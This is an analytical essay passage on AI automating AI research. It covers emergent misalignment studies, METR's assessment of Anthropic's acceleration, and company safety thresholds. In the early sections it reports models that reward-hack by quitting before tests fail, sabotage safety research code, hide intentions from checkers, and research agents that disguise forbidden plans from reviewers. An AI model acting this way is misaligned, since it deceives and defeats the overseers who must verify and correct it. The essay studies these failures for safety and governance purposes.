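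Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison of eight open models and 13 training sets, including incorrect advice as well as insecure code. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after, their measure is:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to 0.001 for a recent Qwen model. Size made no clear difference, which doesn't fit well with the earlier finding, although all eight models were well below 200 billion parameters. The Qwen result may reflect the training method, since the add-on changed attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Each model was trained only once on each training set.

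After training on insecure code, these models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study, but their rate of discriminatory answers rose, with a shift of 0.18, and deception rose in every model. A developer who checks a successor with one short set of questions could therefore approve a model that has changed in a way those questions don't cover.

### From cheating on tests to poor safety research

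Developers wouldn't knowingly train a commercial model on sabotaged code, but they do accidentally reward cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this could have similar effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding exercises, either through extra documents in its training text or through its instructions. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on real exercises from Anthropic's own training that allowed this cheating. In one trick, the program quits before any test can fail, and the grader counts that as a pass.

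Once the model learned to cheat on the exercises, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also sometimes hid its intentions from the people checking it.

The sabotage result matters most here because it connects two steps of the argument. A successor could learn to cheat from a carelessly written grader, and the company might then ask it to help make the next model safe. The researchers chose exercises they knew the model could cheat on and told it how, but the exercises were real and the training never directly rewarded sabotage.

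They also found three remedies, which *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists as preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but the wider misalignment falls by 75–90%. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiments, the harm did not spread when the request made the bad code legitimate.

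Attempts to repeat the finding outside Anthropic have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used open models and public programming problems. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The post that lists the remedies found no egregious misalignment when models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Differences in the models, the exercises or the added documents could explain the different results, but outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training.

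*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested inoculating a model before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. The misalignment spread anyway. Teaching a model a convenient belief in advance may not work as well as telling it what is acceptable while it trains.

Preventing the cheating takes constant work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes to its training exercises across 114 code repositories during the run, even though the exercises had been checked before it began. Some public exercises gave away the answer. One returned the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct fix in the project's history. If AI agents write the next set of exercises, someone will have to find the mistakes in those too.

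### AI agents that repair another model

More hopeful evidence suggests that AI can remove bad traits. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of them at Anthropic or its fellowship programme, published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking.

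For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result and trained the model. It could see its scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. It also couldn't use a stronger model to write the training data. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

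share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards even progress across benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while closing half the gap on each gives 0.5. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

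The agents reduced all ten faults. The leading methods improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The models also did better in nearly all of the conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change their results.

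The comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts and partly through luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents could win easily. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge most of this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. The search would be cheap, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

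Monitoring also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the researcher and its checkers could share blind spots.

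### The last alignment work that people do

Conitzer accepts that AI can help with alignment research, but he objects to fully automating it because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people do. If people put such a system in charge of recursive self-improvement and then take no further part, everything afterwards depends on whether its goals are acceptable at the start.

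He doubts that people could do this last piece well, because they don't yet have a clear idea of what self-improvement might lead to. He notes that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly saw them coming. He thinks relying on an automated alignment process would be a desperate gamble, though he concedes it would be better than nothing if companies go ahead anyway.

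One reply is that nobody has to automate everything. His objection doesn't apply to the agents that repaired small models, because people set their goals and chose their tests. It would apply if the company also let agents choose the tests, and Conitzer expects people to have trouble staying involved once the process becomes fast and its judgements complex.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that the same open-ended methods can make AI development safer. He cites systems he and his colleagues have worked on that automatically search leading models for surprising abilities and failures. This partly answers the worry about faults that nobody has built a test for. However, something still has to recognise an unfamiliar behaviour as a fault, and Clune has a commercial interest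 in the answer. He also believes that self-improving AI is inevitable, so he argues in part that careful people should be the ones to build it.

Conitzer considers one exception, in which the automated researcher might keep getting human input by consulting faithful simulations of people. But nobody can make such simulations now. An imperfect one would depend on what an AI system had learned about people, and getting that right is already part of alignment.

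His argument is weaker if alignment comes in degrees. An AI researcher with minor faults might still produce a successor with fewer, which might do the same in turn, so people wouldn't have to get everything right at the start. But the researcher would have to notice faults that it may share. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a project that knows it has found no way to align the next model from one that wrongly believes it has succeeded. In the first case, the company can stop. Better automated research would help in the first case, but it could make the second more likely if its reports were more convincing and had no fewer hidden errors.

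### A predecessor in charge of a stronger model

None of these experiments gives a model real control over the training of a stronger successor. The closest is an early test in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce the ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best needed only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

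That is an impressive result for so little data, but the stronger model scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only two points above Sonnet 5. The stronger model's initial training had already included some examples relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not change the training method, and people chose the faults, the audit and the rules for rejecting a solution. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that usually makes a model more capable, or whether Sonnet 5 had passed on any faults of its own.

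The experiments on inherited traits have different limitations. In subliminal learning, the teacher and student start from the same model, and the teacher isn't trying to influence the student. Researchers also gave the teacher the trait, so they know what to look for. The insecure-code and cheating experiments show what faults in training can do, but people introduced those faults deliberately too. It remains unknown how often a capable research agent would introduce one by accident.

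A more direct test would give a model a known, harmless fault and let it choose the data, exercises and graders for training a clearly more capable model. A separate team, unaware of the fault, would then examine the new model before letting it train another. Even this test could miss the worst case. Unlike a liking for owls, a habit of cheating helps a model score well in training, so further training could strengthen it at every step.

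## Measurements of AI-assisted research inside the laboratories

Small experiments can't show how much AI speeds up a company that is building its next large model. The companies hold the records that could show this, and until late 2026 outsiders mostly relied on the figures the companies chose to publish. Anthropic then gave METR, the organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, access to some of its internal data.

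### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concludes that Anthropic was by then probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the study held this view, and they wrote that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

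*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what its staff saw at Anthropic. They saw information including test scores for unreleased models, years of figures on the efficiency of training methods, training compute, headcount, the volume of code, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that Claude had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the investigators worked only from records and conversations and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

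Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that a conclusion rested on redacted evidence, but not what the evidence was. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The second reason is fair if speed is part of the danger, but the cuts still leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

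### Growth on the benchmark index

The evidence that Anthropic did let METR publish centres on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, puts its size at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have taken every test, so the index uses a statistical method called item response theory. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on one shared scale, and looks for the values that best fit the recorded results. In its simplest form:

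expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. With a = 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model with ability 10 points higher should score 73%, and one 20 points higher should score 88%.

METR plotted each model's ability against time and fitted two straight lines, one up to October 2025 and one after it. The second line is 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user's page of brief notes, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Anthropic's models therefore improved roughly as much in one year as they previously had in two.

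Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model it had already released, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

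The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also doesn't cover the index's assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, which is needed because difficulty has no natural unit. If the hardest benchmarks are harder than assumed, the same test results mean a bigger gain in ability. Other assumptions give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR judged that most of them fit the data about equally well.

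Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that METR's other checks were more reassuring. METR changed the statistical method, swapped benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version gave a result near two. The assumption about difficulty may therefore be the least certain part of the calculation.

### Why extra training compute doesn't explain it

Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, as it did before October 2025. If compute grows by the same factor each year, it should add about the same number of index points each year, and the line stays straight. Compute could make the line steeper only by growing by a larger factor than before. METR had the company's figures for training compute and is confident that this didn't happen.

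If Anthropic's scale works like Epoch's public one, where 6.5 points correspond to 2.7 times the training compute, an extra 14 points a year would require the annual growth factor of training compute to be about 8.5 times as large. A company that used to quadruple its training compute each year would have to multiply it by 34 instead.

This argument is compatible with a sudden jump in ability, because compute can grow steadily over several years while one model takes an unusually large share of it. According to Rodriguez, Ord has pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that test scores improved only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay redrew METR's graph similarly and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one,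 also fits the data quite well.

| How the recent scores are read | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 documentation, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Allowance for the size of the Mythos training run (Ord) | 1.4 |

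The main public evidence that progress was more than a one-time jump comes from the later unreleased models, whose scores kept climbing steeply after Mythos. But dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and suspects that each pair comes from the same pre-trained model at different stages. The scores within each pair differ by under two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, the new data points partly repeat the public ones and add less evidence than they seem to.

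Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that wasn't redacted. This is a reasonable defence of METR, but it doesn't help an outsider choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the October 2026 acceleration to AI, and calls the figure a subjective estimate with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before, and the share applies to the extra speed, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

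Some of the public evidence that AI contributed to the acceleration comes from its timing. The index starts rising faster around October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help. One researcher also told METR in an interview that staff used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. However, another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

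A model that employees start using in October can't have helped design a model that finished training in September. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies to a year later. As Rodriguez explains the reasoning, a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but none of them explains why it lasted.

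The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for why the doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement in late 2025 has lasted. OpenAI's models went through a very similar change in 2024, when their rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled and stayed at the new level. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coding agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so their doubling could be the same gain from the same kind of training, a year later.

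Epoch AI's study of trends strengthens the comparison. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and reasoning models appeared to be the cause. So a change of training method can produce a lasting increase in speed with little help from AI. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and may have had good grounds for rejecting this explanation of Anthropic's acceleration, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out. If a new kind of training was the cause, Anthropic's progress should continue at about its present rate, whereas if AI doing research was the cause, progress should speed up again as the AI improves.

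Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against rivals' models instead of its own past ones. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli partially checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he ended up convinced.

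AI has contributed to research mostly by helping people. Employees told METR that fully autonomous work had contributed much less, though there were early signs of it in several parts of the training process. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Twelvefold productivity and eightfold code

Anthropic's staff believe that AI helps them far more than the index suggests. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack channels, their average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

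METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 for its small sample, coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

A report that AI makes work 12 times as fast can be sincere even if the company progresses only about twice as fast. If half the time between models goes on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half on training runs and other waiting that it doesn't shorten, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54 of what it was. Progress is then about 1.8 times as fast.

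The volume of code is easier to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much finished code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled the average researcher's output. He assumed that each line was as useful and as concise as before 2025, and all of the several standard economic models he tried gave a figure above two. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. When he published the analysis, Claude had checked his mathematics, but no human other than Kwa had.

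A reader of Kwa's note objected to one of these models, in which every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes none. The researcher can finish twice as many projects, and so writes twice as much code. If the researcher instead writes eight times as much, either coding used to take seven-eighths of the job or each project now contains much more code than it needs. Some extra code, such as better tests, may be worth having, but it doesn't measure research.

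### What the companies count

Each company defines its own measure of automation, and some of these sound alike but count very different things.

| Company | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision |
| OpenAI | "Automated research intern", September 2026 | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days |
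| Google | Well over 30%, April 2025 | Code that involved staff accepting suggestions from AI |

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. If Anthropic counted code the same way when it reported an AI share of 80% and an eightfold increase in code, people were still writing up to 1.6 times as much code as in 2021–2024. Most of Claude's code would then be code that nobody would otherwise have written.

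The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rose very quickly from under 1% in February 2026. This figure is the closest to a measure of AI doing research, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with what employees told METR about fully autonomous work. One possible reason is that the index measures how much work Claude leads, and a lot of that work may be routine. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the index partly depends on Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

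OpenAI's "research intern" is a level of ability, not a share of the company's work. OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had reached this level, with people still directing the work. Its next target, for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment. Google's figure, which chief executive Sundar Pichai gave to investors, is more than a year old. It can include suggestions that finish a programmer's line, so it is a poor comparison for code that an agent writes from a short request.

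Sarma and colleagues at RAND found in October 2026 that no company, from the leading laboratories to the main hardware vendors, systematically reports how much of its research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in its models come from AI's ideas. The last of these would reveal most about recursive self-improvement, and none of the figures in the table measures it. RAND also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding is consistent with METR's later account of Anthropic, but it can't cover systems that companies haven't disclosed.

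Published figures can also lag behind private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, the level at which it had promised extra precautions. METR, which also read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was technically true but misleading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

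### Naam's case against acceleration

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay arguing that AI progress was not accelerating. He cited, among other evidence, OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he read as flat. If AI were already speeding up research in a self-reinforcing way, he had good reason to expect some sign of it in those results.

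METR's data weaken Naam's argument about Anthropic. thezvi concedes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change. But the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which Naam couldn't include, make that argument much harder to sustain.

Nostalgebraist's case is stronger for the industry as a whole. In his reading of Epoch's index, the best available models have sped up once, in 2024, and have improved at a roughly constant rate since. If AI-assisted research had doubled the pace again, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic's gain after 2025 went largely into catching up with OpenAI. Now that it has caught up, the industry's best scores provide a more direct test. They should also start to rise faster if Anthropic stays in front and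 keeps its recent pace.

Even then, a change of leader could produce part of the increase. Todd describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025, which did not require either company to grow faster.

METR's results are also consistent with what Naam wrote about research tasks. Its estimate covers clearly specified tasks with gradable answers, and deciding which question is worth asking is not such a task. There is also some evidence that the index misses progress. METR noted that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not begun to rise much faster, even as AI started solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

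### From a faster laboratory to a dangerous successor

An acceleration of this size, if AI is its main cause, supports the claim that companies automate AI research early. It also leaves people less time to check each model. A safety team that used to have a year to study 15 points of improvement now has about six months. AI can speed up the team's work too, but probably by less, because much of that work can't be scored reliably.

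A doubling doesn't show that the process is self-reinforcing. METR's second line is straight, so the analysis describes a company that sped up once and then kept a steady pace. In an intelligence explosion the line would keep bending upwards, but one year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to distinguish a single bend from the start of a curve. METR did think the acceleration might itself be increasing. It found no serious shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but its view of those limits changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

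The index gives almost no information about what a successor would do with its abilities. A model that shares its developers' goals and one that only appears to could get identical scores on a programming benchmark. Progress can also speed up while the risk remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, though it also thought that progress was already speeding up considerably. A company could also build a dangerous successor without any acceleration.

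Other records would reveal more about that risk. Anthropic could report how many of its training exercises and graders Claude wrote, how many of those a person had read, and how often someone found a serious fault. It could also report how long employees use a new model for research before anyone outside the company tests it. Part of that record already exists, because METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. METR has benchmark scores for Models 2, 3 and 4, but its staff never tried those models, so the assessment can't describe how they behave.

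## Developers' thresholds for AI that does AI research

Leading AI companies publish rules that list the abilities they would treat as dangerous and the precautions they would take if a model acquired them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include AI research in their lists, alongside dangers such as help with biological weapons. The rules are fairly good evidence of what the companies believe, since a company has little commercial reason to call one of its most valuable uses of AI dangerous. They are weaker evidence of what the companies will do, because each company can change its own rules.

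Anthropic accepts much of the argument about dangerous successors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) says that automating AI research could by itself make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. It also warns that models used inside AI companies may be able to "manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed". The policy adds that by the time AI can do most AI research, it may also produce much of the evidence about whether new models are safe, and that people should consider whether AI has tampered with that evidence.

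### Why research needs a different kind of threshold

A model crosses Anthropic's first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The harm also requires a person who wants to cause it. Testers can ask the model for that help and judge the answers, and if the answers are too helpful, the company can add filters that block such requests.

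A threshold for AI research has to trigger on the model's skill at research, or on its effect on the company's progress, before anything has gone wrong. Filtering requests wouldn't work, because a request to improve a training run looks the same whether the successor turns out safe or dangerous, and it is the work the company wants done. The model that does the work may also never take a harmful action itself. The threshold has to apply from the day employees start using the model, which may be months before customers can.

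AI models' skill at research is getting harder to test. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. By August, its best tests based on research tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished strong models from one another, which leaves the pace of progress as the main thing to measure.

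### Three definitions

The table paraphrases the rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| Company | Ability that counts | Speed-up that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
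| OpenAI, "High" | Every researcher in effect gains a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

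*At Anthropic, meeting either condition is enough. DeepMind treats its two as separate levels.*

OpenAI has the strictest written rule. A model at the High level requires stronger security, and at the Critical level the company would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. But the speed condition for Critical is very demanding. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for four months, OpenAI would have made the equivalent of 20 months of 2024 progress before the condition was clearly met. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, could trigger the halt earlier, but someone would have to judge whether a model met it.

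At both of its levels, DeepMind asks for better protection against theft of a model's weights. It also extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models, and those reviews matter more for this argument than reviews before public release.

### What Anthropic promises to do

Anthropic's main promise for this threshold is an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with Claude's intended character. It also promises ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and Risk Reports on all of this. At least one outside expert would review the reports. These precautions are substantial, but they would all allow the research to continue.

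Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. The policy does not require a delay in the most likely case, a close race with rivals whose safety is doubtful, though Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider a pause.

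Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. A player in one of Conitzer's games who expects the other to start anyway reasons the same way. The argument may be correct, but rivals who all accept it will all keep going.

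Critics doubt that the new policy binds Anthropic to much. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and says it is especially inadequate on automated research. Another post there, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic has also written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. This is a large gap because the danger from automated research arises inside the company.

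### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

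METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. So the model had been in use for months before the case for its safety was convincing, and some of the most convincing evidence came from that use.

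Anthropic's second report, published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers models in use on 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had been sceptical of such documents, credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before.

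In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

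METR's conclusion is therefore close to what Anthropic had written in private. They disagreed mainly about what to tell the public. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference matters because crossing a threshold of two triggers new duties.

### Twice as fast as what?

By October, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report and the policy that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

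Her reading is reasonable, but the policy's wording makes the answer less clear. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It also has to be twice as fast as the rate Anthropic would expect now without that help.

On METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI multiplies the pace by:

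2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Anthropic would then be working twice as fast as it used to, but only 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, so it would miss the second condition. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to meet both conditions, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The first condition is uncertain too, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, so the company could decide it had crossed the threshold before its progress doubled.

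The definition has changed repeatedly. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that doubling progress means getting two years of improvement in one, not making researchers twice as productive. In its example, a company's better algorithms and extra compute are together equivalent to multiplying its training compute by nine each year. At double the pace, a year's progress would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). In the basic growth equation with α = 0.6, a company would need about 3.2 times the research effort to double its pace. So even if Kwa is right that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, that alone wouldn't cross the threshold.

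Anthropic revised the definition again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covered. The new definition does not count the threshold as crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is still constant or slowing. Anthropic explained that something else might then keep cancelling out the gains from AI, so there would be less reason to expect an explosion. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

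Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR's findings, promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. By 24 November, TechCrunch had run a story headlined "Anthropic warns that it's very close to RSI capability", which Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) lists as further reading. "Very close" suggests that Anthropic doesn't think it has reached that capability. But the company may still have crossed the threshold in its own policy, since a doubling of progress is a much weaker condition than AI that builds its successor by itself.

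### Does speed measure danger?

One objection to a threshold based on speed is that a successor's danger doesn't depend on how fast it was developed. A laboratory could double its pace by using AI as a fast programmer while people read every grader and chose every training exercise. Another could have AI design almost all of its next model but progress at its usual rate because a shortage of chips limited its experiments. The second laboratory is closer to the danger, but only the first would meet Anthropic's speed condition. The July revision made this explicit. Anthropic's other condition, that models could replace the entire research staff, might apply to the second laboratory, but not if people still did a tenth of the work.

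A defender can reply that the threshold is only meant to start a closer examination, so it should be possible to cross it while the risk is still low. Faster progress leaves less time to study each model, which is a danger in its own right, and a company can measure its pace more easily than it can measure whether people still understand what their AI is doing. METR's review of the August report supports this use of the threshold, since METR called the risk low even though it thought the company might have crossed the threshold.

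I would find that reply more convincing if the alarm were quick.

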